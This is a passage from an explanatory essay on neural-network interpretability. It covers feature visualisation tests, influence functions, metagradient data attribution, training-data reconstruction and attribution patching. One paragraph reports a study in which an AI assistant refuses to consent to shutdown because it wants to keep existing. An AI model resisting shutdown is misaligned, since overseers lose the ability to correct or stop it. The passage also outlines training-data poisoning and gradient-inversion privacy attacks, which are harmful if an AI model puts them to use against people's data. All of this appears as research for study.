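Even for a weighted sum of two inputs, knowing where the output is highest and lowest isn't enough to predict it elsewhere. If the output is a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2, with a and both inputs between 0 and 1, the highest value is at (1, 1) and the lowest is at (0, 0), whatever a is. The output at (1, 0) is a, which could be almost any value between 0 and 1. Geirhos and colleagues found full guarantees only for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input, among the classes of function they considered. A user who knows that the function can't change steeply can also tell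 whether an activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but pictures can be informative without one. For example, someone who knows that the function is a weighted sum can tell from the pictures that neither input lowers the output, even though the pictures don't determine a. Like the impossibility theorem for attribution methods, this theorem is about the worst case, so a rule that fails badly on one strange image might still work for most photographs. The user in the theorem also sees only the two extremes, whereas a researcher can look at photographs that activate the unit moderately.

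### Making generated images more natural

Generated images may fail the similarity test because they activate the network in unnatural ways. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) address this by matching the activations of real images instead of maximising activations. They collect photographs of a class, or pieces of photographs that strongly activate a unit, and search for an image that produces a similar distribution of activations in several layers.

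Their program compares the two sets of activations by sorting both and pairing them by rank. If a feature map has the activations (3, 0, 1) for the generated image and (1, 5, 2) for the reference, the search moves the 3 towards 5, the 0 towards 1 and the 1 towards 2. The generated image therefore has to contain the same amount of each feature as the reference, but not in the same places. This discourages the repeated patterns that ordinary searches produce.

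Matching alone would also copy things that appear alongside what a unit responds to. Photographs of birds often contain grass, so the picture for a unit that responds to beaks might include grass. Görgün and colleagues reduce this copying by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit, which they calculate with layer-wise relevance propagation.

VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the class in 66.6 percent of VITAL's pictures for ResNet-50, compared with 12.9 percent for MACO, an earlier method, and 69.1 percent for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's pictures higher than those from other methods, and their own descriptions of VITAL's pictures came closer to the correct class.

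But the real photographs help determine the picture, so we should expect people to recognise it. As with other priors, some details may come from the photographs instead of the network. The relevance weights should reduce this, though they come from an attribution method that has its own problems.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) mentions two other recent methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, which search for a prompt that makes an image generator produce an image the unit responds to. It argues that representing an image as a prompt inevitably loses information, and proposes EnergyDPS to avoid this. Generated images also have the same drawback as the learned priors of 2016.

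### Asking people to predict a unit

A picture that people recognise may still not help them understand the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well example images helped people predict the activations of feature maps in Inception-V1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it very little. These were either generated images or photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, they thought would activate the feature map strongly. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

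The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 percent of the time with generated images, and close to 50 percent of the time with no images to help them. With photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, they were right 92 percent of the time. They were also more confident with photographs than with generated images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

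In a second experiment, 23 people answered correctly 72 percent of the time with generated images and 91 percent of the time with photographs. Experts did no better than other participants, and feature maps that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones.

The test images were photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage over generated images. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how networks handle natural images. I think that is right for most uses of an image classifier, but their experiment can't show whether generated images are better for understanding how a network responds to unnatural inputs, such as adversarial examples.

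### Larger and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test online with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

With photographs to help them, participants answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and the latest designs were slightly harder, though most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Generated images were less helpful than photographs for all nine networks. They were significantly more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version, though still far less helpful than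 photographs. The improvement fits the earlier finding that searches on adversarially trained networks produce more recognisable pictures.

In the main experiment, the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least out of the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder for two of the networks by choosing slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply when people had example photographs to help them, and came close to guessing when they had generated images. Both kinds of picture evidently helped people recognise a unit's strongest responses much more than its ordinary ones. The theorem describes the same gap in the worst case, and this experiment found it in real units.

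In May 2026, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a flaw in the test, which they reported in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have had to guess, but they were right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could still use the weakly activating images to rule out an answer. If those all show corn, for example, the photograph of corn is probably wrong.

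The correction reverses one of the earlier comparisons. ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32, at 83 percent to 80, but it was 23 points above its own baseline, while ViT-B/32 was more than 26 points above its own. Small differences between networks in these studies therefore mean little.

However, photographs probably still have an advantage over generated images. Borowski and colleagues also ran a version with a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so participants couldn't rule anything out in this way. They were right 73 percent of the time with a photograph and about 64 percent with a generated image.

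To avoid the flaw, Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Participants saw a generated image, nine photographs and heat maps of where a feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words.

The study covered six vision transformers and 377 participants. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, an ordinary classifier scored 86, while four general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. This supports the conclusion that more capable networks aren't automatically easier to understand. Participants were most confident in their descriptions for one of those four models, DINOv2, although it had the lowest score on the clicking task. Participants saw all the images together, so the study can't show how much the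 generated ones helped.

Colin and colleagues also found that models with features active in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among individual units and found no reliable one. Six models are too few to settle the question. The correct place to click also came from an attribution map, though a different attribution method gave broadly the same ranking.

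Even a perfectly designed test of this kind measures whether pictures are useful for a task, not whether they are correct. Someone who thinks a unit detects dogs when it really detects fur will still do well if the furry things in the test are dogs. A correct picture may also be useless because nobody can make sense of it.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the test by replacing the participants with a program, which takes it one step further from the network. Colin and colleagues describe the program as using the visual similarity between images. Its scores agree well with the human results and, according to the project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reproduce the 2023 ranking of networks. Researchers can therefore test far more units than they could pay people to judge.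 But because the program closely reproduces human answers, it may also reproduce the flaws in the questions people were asked.

### The case for generated images

Defenders of feature visualisation have two main replies to these results. One is that generated images can separate causes that occur together in photographs, such as a dog's eyes and its face. *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 paper that introduced the method most of these experiments used, made this argument.

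If generated images show what causes a unit to activate, they should help people predict what happens when part of a photograph is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a square in grey-brown or a similar average colour. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where it lowered the activation least. Participants chose the copy they thought still activated the unit more.

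With 50 people in each group, accuracy was 67 percent with generated images, 66 to 67 percent with photographs or other kinds of reference image, and 60 percent with no reference images. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have given 63 percent. Generated images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better, so carelessness probably does not explain the participants' low accuracy.

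The test was rather coarse because all the squares were the same size, so a square might cover the whole face when the unit responded only to the eyes. Generated images could still have an advantage for finer distinctions, but anyone who claims this needs an experiment that shows it. One reason for doubt is that Görgün and colleagues developed VITAL's relevance weights partly because ordinary searches can add irrelevant features such as grass.

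The other reply is that generated images are for forming hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree, and recommend the images for exploration but not for confirmation, and always alongside other methods. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the same approach to features found by a different method. It uses the features to suggest hypotheses, then tests those hypotheses with controlled interventions.

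Some evidence supports this defence. The generated pictures of branches without birds, described in the section on demonstrations, led researchers to discover that a captioning network would mention a bird that wasn't there. Similarly, in VITAL, the units most relevant to the pineapple class seemed to respond to groups of fruit. Görgün and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, because many of the training photographs showed pineapples among other fruit. Testing the network on photographs of a single pineapple would show whether this affects its answers.

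A misleading picture does less harm when researchers use it only to suggest a hypothesis, because a good follow-up test will reject a wrong one. It can still waste time, and a researcher who trusts a reassuring picture may never run the test that would have found a problem. The successes are also individual cases, and people are more likely to publish a hunch that worked than one that didn't. A fair trial would give some researchers generated images and others photographs for the same units, then count how many of each group's hypotheses were correct. Photographs did well in the prediction experiments, so I wouldn't assume that generated images would do better.

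## Retraining and reconstruction tests: working back to the training data

Everything a network has learned came from its training data, so another way to explain an output is to look for the training examples that led to it. These explanations are easier to check than heat maps or generated pictures, because researchers can remove the examples, retrain the network and see whether the output changes, or compare a reconstructed training image with the real one.

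### Influence functions

Leaving out each of a million training examples in turn would take a million training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the results without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks. The formula estimates only how a given output would change if a given example counted slightly less in training.

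Let f be the number we want to explain, such as the loss on a test image. If a training example z gets a small amount of extra weight ε, then

change in f ≈ −ε × (gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z).

Removing z from a set of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n. Both gradients are with respect to the network's weights. The gradient of the loss on z shows which way training on z moves the weights, and it is tiny if the network already predicts z correctly and with high confidence. The gradient of f shows which weight changes affect the output.

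H is the Hessian of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives how far the weights move. If the curvature is 100 along one weight and 0.01 along another, the same gradient moves the second weight 10,000 times as far, because moving it raises the loss on the other training examples less.

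Suppose a model outputs its single weight for every input, and the training examples have targets of 1, 2, 3 and 6. With half the squared error as the loss, the best weight is the average, 3. The curvature is 1 and the gradient of the loss on the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing this example will change the output by −3/4 = −0.75. Retraining on the other three gives 2, a change of −1. The estimate is too small because the formula assumes a slight change to the training data, and this example is a quarter of it. With 1,000 examples and the same gradient, the estimate would be off by 0.1%.

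A program can multiply the gradient of f by H⁻¹ once and then combine the result with the gradient of each training example. Koh and Liang did this using Hessian-vector products, so they never had to write out H.

They checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining. For a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between them was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. However, after removing each example from the convolutional network's training data, they continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again. This keeps the new network close to the old one and makes the effect of the removal easier to predict.

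In another test, they knew in advance what would cause the model's mistakes. They removed most of the children from a set of diabetic patients, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. They then trained a model on this data to predict readmission, and it got many children wrong. For one of these mistakes, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. This was hard to see from the model's weights alone, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child.

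They also used influence to decide how to alter training images. They took a large image network and retrained only its top layer, on 1,800 images, to distinguish dogs from fish. Then, for each of the 591 test images that the network got right, they altered one training image by an amount too small to see and retrained the layer. This reversed the answer for 335 of the test images. Altering ten training images for each test image reversed all but one of the answers. These reversals are direct evidence that the predictions depended on particular training images, though a network that learned all of its layers from more data would probably be harder to attack.

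### What the estimate measures in deep networks

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that only one set of weights achieves it. Deep networks usually meet neither condition. In 2020, Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates for neural networks often failed to predict the effect of retraining, and called them fragile.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three causes. First, the formula describes a small move away from the trained weights, but retraining usually starts from the original initial weights, and a deep network can end up somewhere quite different. Second, damping, a constant added to the curvature because H may otherwise have no usable inverse, holds the weights near their old values. Third, most training stops before the loss reaches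 its minimum, so some of the change after further training comes from fitting the other examples better. Errors in the approximation itself were much smaller.

They concluded that the formula approximates the result of a different procedure, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. This starts from the trained network and looks for weights that minimise

(mismatch with the trained network's own predictions) + ε × (loss on z) + (λ/2) × (distance from the trained weights)²

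where λ is the damping. With a negative ε, the procedure makes the network forget z while otherwise changing as little as possible.

The table shows the correlation between influence estimates and each of three measured effects of removing an example from a set of handwritten digits. A correlation of 1 is perfect.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continuing from the trained weights | PBRF |
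|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are rough. LeNet's rank correlation with the PBRF was just 0.52, which suggests that a few large effects produced much of the 0.93. Still, the difference between the last column and the others is too large and consistent to be an accident.

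Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are therefore accurate for a different question, and that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. That defence is reasonable for those tasks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model would have given the same answer without a certain document in its training data, which is a question about retraining.

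### Influence in language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest network it had been used on before had 300 million. The main obstacle was computing H⁻¹. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table, H, has a trillion entries. The paper's approximation treats each layer separately and assumes that the activations entering it are unrelated to the backward signals reaching it. Two tables of about a million entries each, plus a correction for each weight, can then replace the full table.

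In one example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses, saying it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were about unrelated subjects, such as Israeli coalition politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, hopes its crew will stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. Larger models also showed more abstract connections between training passages and answers in programming and mathematics, and across languages.

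Influence was also spread over many training passages, which suggests that typical answers don't come from memorising a few texts. Grosse and colleagues concluded that role-playing comes mainly from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning.

None of these conclusions rests on retraining. Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with the PBRF and say they don't address how well the PBRF captures training. They also searched only part of the training data and left out the attention layers. Nobody trained a 52-billion-parameter model without the Hal passage to see if the assistant would still object to being shut down. Because influence was so spread out, removing that one passage would probably have made little difference.

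Influence methods can be tested properly on small models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of data to test three such methods on grammar and factual knowledge. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question, and the kind of relevance differed between grammar and factual knowledge. We therefore can't tell from a high score alone what made the example matter.

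*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked influence scores on a language model with 67 million parameters by training 270 models, each with a different group of sentences removed. According to the paper, this check doesn't establish that the scores predict the size of a removal's effect, and repeating it on a bigger model would exceed the study's budget. The paper also notes that influence functions may miss redundancy. If 100 sentences teach the same fact, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each can score near zero even though the model depends on the group.

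### Differentiating through the whole training run

Influence functions start from the finished network and use the curvature of its loss to estimate how training on different data would have changed it. The alternative is to treat the whole training run as one long computation and do a backward pass through it. This produces a metagradient, the derivative of the final output with respect to choices made before training, such as how much weight each example gets.

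Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0 and is again the output. It trains for one step on example A, with a target of 2, and one step on example B, with a target of 4. Each step moves w halfway to the target, multiplied by how much the example counts, which is a for A and b for B. The first step gives w = a. The second gives

w = a + 0.5·b·(4 − a) = a + 2b − 0.5·a·b.

With a = b = 1, the final output is 2.5. A backward pass starts at the end and computes a derivative of 1.5 for b. It then carries the signal back through the second step, which halves it, and computes a derivative of 0.5 for a. These derivatives give predicted outputs of 2 if A is dropped and 1 if B is dropped, and both predictions are exact. The predicted output if both are dropped is 0.5, but the actual output would be 0 because the effects of A and B interact.

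The scores also apply to only one training run. If training uses B first, w goes to 2 and stays there, because A's target is also 2. A's derivative is then 0 instead of 0.5, although the data are the same.

The difficulty with a real network is memory, because the backward pass now needs the weights at every training step as well as the activations. Storing every intermediate value would take terabytes even for a toy network that recognises digits, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025).

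Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, avoided storing the weights by running the training steps themselves in reverse. They used gradient descent with momentum, in which the weights w have a velocity v:

new v = γ·v − (1 − γ)·g

new w = w + α·(new v)

Here g is the gradient of the training loss, α sets the step size, and γ, which is less than 1, determines how much of the old velocity remains. To undo a step, the program subtracts α·(new v) from the new weights to recover the old ones. It then recomputes g at the old weights and solves the first equation for the old v.

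Running training backwards works perfectly with exact numbers, but on a computer it "fails utterly" because each multiplication by γ loses digits. For example, halving and rounding down turns both 6 and 7 into 3, so the original number can't be recovered from the result. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore stored only the lost information. With γ = 0.9, this took 200 times less memory than storing the whole run. They used the resulting gradients to tune training settings, including a separate step size for each layer at each of 100 steps, and to design a training set of ten digit images, starting from blanks. They also found that large step sizes made training chaotic, and the gradient was then of little use for predicting the effect of a change large enough to be useful.

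Engstrom and colleagues applied checkpointing to training steps instead of layers. Their algorithm, REPLAY, divides the run into segments and divides each segment again when the backward pass reaches it. With 1,000 steps and ten segments at each level, this takes the equivalent of about four training runs and storage for roughly 30 states. REPLAY computes exact metagradients for models with billions of parameters.

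An exact metagradient can still be useless, because it can be infinite. Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values for standard training procedures, so they modified the procedures until small changes in the data had smooth effects. They could then use gradient steps to improve or damage a training set. In one test, they corrupted part of the data for a classifier of small photographs and lowered its accuracy from 92 to 78 percent. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91 percent.

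### Predicting the effect of leaving data out

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, used REPLAY to compute exact influences instead of approximating them. They fixed the initial weights and the order of the data, so that the only difference between two runs was which examples they included. The test then works as follows:

1. Remove a random subset of the training examples, such as 1 percent, and retrain.
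2. Measure the new network's loss on a test example and compare it with the loss the method predicted.
3. Repeat with many subsets and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

For a classifier of small photographs, the average correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC's was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. One of them, the method Grosse and colleagues had used, made predictions of the wrong order of magnitude.

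Part of this gap comes from a difference in aims. Earlier methods are designed to predict the average result over many training runs, whereas MAGIC predicts one run with all the randomness fixed, which is what matters for explaining a model that already exists. MAGIC's predictions got worse with larger subsets, up to 20 percent of the data, for the same reason that dropping both A and B went wrong above. The test also uses random subsets, so a correlation near 1 doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction for removing all the most influential examples at once, which would be a larger change.

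Later studies support the findings that MAGIC's scores are accurate and that they depend on the particular training run. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used MAGIC to study how a set of documents affected a language model during fine-tuning, and got a perfect rank correlation in all ten of its runs. Each run had only five subsets, which a random ranking would put in the right order one time in 120, so the ten results together are much stronger evidence than any one alone. The study repeated the runs with different data orders because a pilot had suggested that scores from one run can contain noise that this test doesn't detect. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe, and that a ranking of the data from one run may not hold for another.

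Explaining one output with MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the photograph classifier, this took 15 minutes, which was 20 to 100 times faster than the earlier methods for a single output. The earlier methods take about the same time however many outputs there are, so they are faster when there are thousands. If a model took a month to train, explaining a single answer with MAGIC would occupy the same hardware for three to five months.

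*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that once a program has computed a metagradient, it can predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data without further training. But both of MAGIC's original language-model tests used fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining. If a training procedure isn't smooth enough, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and starting the analysis from there, but the analysis then misses the effect of the data used in those first steps.

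### Reconstructing training data

Some methods try to recover the training data itself. The oldest, from *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson et al., 2015), targets a whole class, in this case one person. Given a face-recognition model and a person's name, it searches for the image that the model matches to that name with the most confidence. The result was a blurred but recognisable face.

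A one-layer classifier shows why this can work. If its weights start at zero, each training step adds multiples of the training photographs to the weights for each name, positive for that person's photographs and negative for everyone else's. The gradient of the person's score with respect to the input equals those weights, so it is a blend of faces. The blend looks like the person because all the photographs in the class show the same face from similar angles. For a varied class such as "dog", it wouldn't resemble any particular dog. In a deep network, the same search tends to end in noise unless a prior steers it towards faces. The method recovers what the photographs in a class have in common, so even a good likeness needn't match any of them.

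Gradients can reveal individual training examples. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending gradients to a server, while their data stays on the devices. For a unit that adds up weighted inputs and a constant, the derivative for each weight is the backward signal times the corresponding input, and the derivative for the constant is the backward signal alone. Dividing each weight's derivative by the constant's derivative therefore gives the input. In the small network from the earlier sections, y = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the input (3, 1) gives derivatives of (6, 2) for the weights into h1. If h1 also had a constant, currently zero, its derivative would be 2, and dividing (6, 2) by 2 would recover the input (3, 1).

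With several examples in a batch, the device sends only the sum of their gradients. Suppose the second input is (1, 2), which activates h1 but not h2. The derivatives for h1 add up to (8, 6) for the weights and 4 for the constant, and dividing gives (2, 1.5), the average of the two inputs. But only the first input activates h2, so dividing h2's derivatives, (−3, −1) for the weights and −1 for the constant, still gives exactly that input, (3, 1).

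In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a search instead of division. They started with random inputs and labels and adjusted them until their gradients matched the shared ones, which recovered images and text from small batches. Later exact methods use the structure of particular layers, including the way ReLU switches units off for some examples and not others. As batches grow, fewer units respond to only one example, and more combinations of inputs fit the same total gradient. Convolutional layers apply the same weights at many positions and sum the gradients across them, so simple division doesn't work there.

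Haim and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, needed only the finished weights. They relied on a theorem about classifiers with two classes whose output scales with their weights, such as ReLU networks without added constants. If such a network trains for long enough after it has classified every example correctly, its weights approach, apart from their overall size,

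weights = sum over examples of λ_i × (label, 1 or −1) × (gradient of the output for example i)

where λ_i is zero except for the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. They searched for images and values of λ that satisfied this equation, and recovered images that closely matched real training photographs.

They did this with small, fully connected networks trained on a few hundred images. The amount of data matters because each weight supplies only one equation. A network with 4 million weights gives 4 million equations, while 500 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels contain about 1.5 million unknown numbers. 50,000 such images contain about 150 million unknowns, so many different sets of images would fit the equations unless most of the λ's are zero. Even when there are few images, those far from the boundary contribute nothing to the equation. An outsider also has no real images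 to compare the results with, so can't easily tell a true reconstruction from a failed one.

### From examples to rules

Knowing which examples a network depends on does not show what it learned from them. Koh and Liang found that one of the training images that most helped their dog-and-fish classifier recognise a clownfish was a photograph of a dog. Retraining without the photograph could confirm that it helped, but would not show whether the network had used its colour, its background or something else. Even if every influential image showed a clownfish, the network might have learned to use the orange colour, the white stripes or the shape of the fins.

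Patterns across many influential examples can suggest a rule the model has learned. Grosse and colleagues found that a training passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. With the order reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero. This suggests that their models learned that one phrase follows another, rather than a relation that works in both directions. Influence scores can't show how a model would answer, so testing this requires giving it questions in both orders.

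Reconstruction provides even less evidence that a network has learned general rules. Recovering an input from a gradient works even on the small untrained network above. Recovering images from trained weights shows that training left a record of particular examples, but the theorem behind it requires only that the network fits its training data, so it would apply equally to a network that had only memorised shuffled labels.

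## Intervention tests: gradients inside language models

Influential training examples can suggest what rule a language model has learned, but not which parts of the model carry it out. Suppose a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Some of its activations must depend on John being the name that appears twice. Researchers look for them by changing activations one at a time and checking whether the answer changes.

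### Activation patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, pairs this prompt with one in which Mary gives the bag, so the right continuation is "John". Activation patching compares the two prompts in three steps:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt, but replace one activation with the stored one.
3. Let the rest of the run continue as usual, and measure the change in the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

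If copying a single activation switches the answer from "John" to "Mary", that is direct causal evidence that the activation is enough to carry the difference between the prompts. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, copying the hidden state affects the answer only when it is done at the position of the second "John". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

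The result concerns only what differs between the two prompts. Both are in English and call for a name, so the test doesn't show how the model recognises that a name should come next.

The direction of copying also matters. Each attention layer has several heads, which move different information between positions. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", copying the activation of either one from the "Mary" run into the "John" run changes the answer, so both look important. Copying one at a time from the "John" run into the "Mary" run changes nothing, because the other head still works. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. GPT-2 Small also has backup heads, which compensate when another head stops working, so removing one head can make it look less important than it is. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*,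 found many variants of the method in use and little consensus on how to choose between them.

The main drawback is computation, because every activation needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so testing each of them at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

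### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. For each activation,

estimated change = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) × gradient,

where the gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to that activation in this run. If the activation is a list of numbers, the program multiplies entry by entry and adds up the products. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster for the heads of GPT-2 XL.

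The small network from the earlier sections, y = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), gives 6 for the input (3, 1) and 4 for (0, 2). The table shows what happens when we copy activations from the second run into the first.

| Activation | At (3, 1) | At (0, 2) | Gradient at (3, 1) | Estimated change in y | Actual change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| h2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
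| Sum inside h1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| Sum inside h2 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

The estimates for h1 and h2 are exact because y is a weighted sum of them. The last estimate is too large because the ReLU's output stays at zero once its input sum falls below zero. Copying the same sum the other way, from (3, 1) into the run on (0, 2), lowers y by 2, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at −2 is zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore use each neuron's activation after the nonlinear function instead of the sum that goes into it.

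The formula resembles gradient times input, except that the baseline comes from the other prompt. This is less arbitrary than comparing an image with a black one, because the model produced both activations.

### Where the estimate fails

The ReLU example has a counterpart in attention. A head decides how much to take from each position by comparing a query vector at the receiving position with a key vector at each source. With two sources, the weight on the first is

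1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

where s is how far its score exceeds the other's. If s is 6, the weight is 0.998 and its slope is only 0.0025. Suppose the other prompt would give an s of 0. The gradient predicts that the weight will fall by about 0.015, but it actually falls by 0.498, to 0.5. The estimate is more than 30 times too small. In Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important activations the estimate missed were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot.

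Large changes cause errors for the same reason. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads but bad for whole hidden states and for the output of the first MLP. Each layer has an MLP, a block of ordinary units that processes every position separately.

Gradient estimates can also be badly wrong when effects nearly cancel. An activation can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the real total is +1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, an error of 10 percent, the estimated total is +0.1, a tenth of the real value.

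Kramár and colleagues support this explanation with three neurons whose effects were badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so the error in its estimate must have another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

### Repairs

Kramár and colleagues fix the attention problem by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example above, they would multiply the attention weight's true drop of 0.498 by the gradient with respect to that weight. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

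To correct for cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 10, so the activation no longer looks unimportant. The averages may exaggerate some effects, but they are meant to avoid missing any. The method with both repairs is called AtP\*.

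A more general fix is to average the gradient over points between the two activations, as integrated gradients does for inputs. In the last row of the table, the activation goes from 2 to −2, and the gradient is −1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half. Multiplying the average gradient, −0.5, by the difference in activation, −4, gives the correct change of 2.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add a term for curvature:

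change ≈ d · gradient + ½ · d · H · d

where d is the difference between the activations and H is the Hessian with respect to the activation. The program needs only the product of H and d, which takes one additional backward pass. This can't help in the ReLU example, because the curvature is zero on both sides of the kink, but most current language models use smooth functions. If d is large, the correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also split the change into several smaller steps.

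*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) replaces the local gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

### Agreement with real patches

Zhang and Wang compared these estimates with real patches on several models and tasks. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Plain attribution patching had errors between 7.4 and 68.7 percent. The table shows some of their results. "Names" means tasks like the John and Mary example, and "facts" means recalling a fact.

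| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Average of ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not tested |

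On the first two rows, both repairs remove most of the error and do about equally well. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for each, so it is unclear why they call averaging infeasible for Llama but could run the five-step correction.

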